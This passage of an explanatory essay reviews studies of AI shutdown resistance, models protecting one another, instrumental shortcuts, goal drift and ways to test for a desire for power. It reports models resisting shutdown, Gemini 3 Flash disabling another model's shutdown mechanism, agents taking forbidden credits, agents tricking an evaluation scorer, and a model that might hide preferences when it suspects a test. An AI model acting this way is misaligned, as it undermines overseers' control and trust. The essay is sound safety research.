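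Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, since Palisade tested the instruction both in the user's message and in the system prompt, where a developer gives general directions. Palisade considered survival behaviour and unclear instructions as explanations, but thought they could not account for everything.

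Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind thought unclear instructions were enough to explain the resistance. They built a similar test and told Gemini 2.5 Pro that allowing shutdown mattered more than solving the problems, and that it should comply by asking for the next problem. It did so in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in every run when they said they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run too.

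In another version, the researchers left the original instructions unchanged but asked for the shutdown only after the models had submitted their answers. All three models again complied every time. This result is the most useful for separating the causes of resistance, because the models still faced shutdown but it no longer interfered with the task. A model that valued staying on for its own sake should have resisted whether or not shutdown interfered with the task.

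The DeepMind results are good evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, but not against reasoning that staying on helps complete a task, which is what Bostrom's argument concerns. In the original test, a model could infer that shutdown would prevent it from finishing the problems, and act on that. A clear instruction may have worked because obeying it took priority over finishing, even though the model could still infer that staying on would help.

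Thorstad adds that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of widespread resistance, and that Palisade tested only one task, in which staying on harmed nobody. He therefore thinks the study provides little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

A later dispute is about models that protect one another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once it removed language stressing the goal's importance. But Dawn Song, who led experiments at two University of California campuses, said that her team's prompts contained no such language. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of working well together.

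If saving the other model did not help with the task, calculation is a poor explanation for why Gemini did it. Gemini could have learned to value other models, but it may have been imitating the many people in human writing who protect their friends. Testing whether Gemini would also save a colleague's favourite spreadsheet would help show whether the history of friendship made the difference.

### Shortcuts that are allowed but useless

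In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, and varied whether the shortcut was allowed, useful or necessary. In one task, a cloud service is about to run short of money. The model can reduce the service's costs and request more time, or take credits from another team without approval.

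Each row below covers 210 runs. The shortcut was useful in every version except the one marked useless.

| Version of the tasks | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rule about the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

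When the shortcut was allowed but useless, the models took it only once in 210 runs. If they had wanted extra credits or access for their own sake, they should have taken the shortcut more often. The test could have missed a weak desire, because the shortcut still required some effort.

Blocking the official procedure made the largest difference, which suggests that models took the shortcut to finish the task. In 74 of the 83 cases where the records clearly supported this interpretation, the models had tried the official procedure first. In a follow-up with two Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 runs, and so did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

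The two Gemini models took two thirds of the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. When the official procedure failed in the cloud task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both could presumably see that the transfer would work, so recognising a useful means was not enough to make a model use it.

Propensity Labs found similarly low rates with *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark in which models manage a simulated computer system. After correcting for errors in the automated judging, it estimated that models sought power in 0% to about 5% of cases. When prompts explicitly told models to seek power, the benchmark detected it every time, so it probably didn't miss obvious attempts. But a model with a slight preference for extra access might act less obviously than one told to seek power.

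In July, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with the evaluation organisation METR, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked for days to trick their evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats. They therefore probably wanted access as a means to that end.

### Temporary goals that last too long

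A model can also keep pursuing a means because of what happened earlier in the same task. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a lasting goal and then a temporary one that was supposed to serve it. In one version, the lasting goal was to reduce emissions and the temporary goal was to make a profit. Over the ten steps after the temporary phase, all of the agents departed further from the lasting goal when that phase had been longer.

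The agents' training had already ended, so the change came from the record of earlier actions that each agent could read, though it looks very much like a habit that outlasts its purpose. Language models learn by predicting how text continues, and a long record of profitable trades makes another profitable trade a likely continuation.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. More recent agents kept maximising a fund's profits, as instructed, even under pressure to abandon that goal. But when they received the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often continued its behaviour. They had not pursued the wrong goal themselves, so they could hardly have come to value it through success. Restarting them without the record would show whether anything else had changed.

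### How to show that a system wants power for itself

None of these experiments tested a system that clearly knew that a means useful in its training had become useless. Keys were useful in the maze agent's training, but nobody could explain to the agent that it had enough of them. The language models could follow such an explanation, but researchers did not know whether the models' training had rewarded gaining credits or access.

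In a better experiment, researchers would train two copies of a model on similar tasks. Administrator access would often help the first copy finish its tasks but never help the second. Neither copy would earn a reward for access itself. The researchers would then give both copies new tasks, each worth 10 points, and offer them access for 1 point. They would explain that access would not help with these tasks and check that both copies predicted the same result with or without it.

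If only the first copy kept buying access, its training would be the likely cause. The prompts would have to avoid stories about ambitious machines and make clear that buying access was optional. The researchers would also have to convince both copies that access would not carry over to later tasks. Otherwise the first copy might buy it in case it became useful.

The first copy might still be acting on a cached value, so the researchers should continue training it on tasks where buying access only lowers its score. If it soon stopped buying access, its earlier purchases would have been a habit it was slow to unlearn. If it continued long after other useless habits had disappeared, that would be better evidence of a final goal. Its persistence would be hard to interpret without comparing it to those other habits, because some training methods correct every kind of mistake slowly.

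Wanting administrator access is also much narrower than wanting power. To test for the broader desire, the researchers would need to offer other kinds of control that the model had never used in training, such as a budget or authority over other agents. If the model gave something up only for administrator access, it would resemble the agent with its keys. Evidence of a general desire for power would be much better if the model did so for every kind of control, with nothing to gain from any of them.

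A model that suspected a test might refuse every offer so that it wouldn't be retrained, so a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one. The number of points a model would give up also matters, because it indicates how strong the desire is. A model that gave up 1 point for useless access but refused to give up 2 would have a weak desire that its other goals could easily outweigh.
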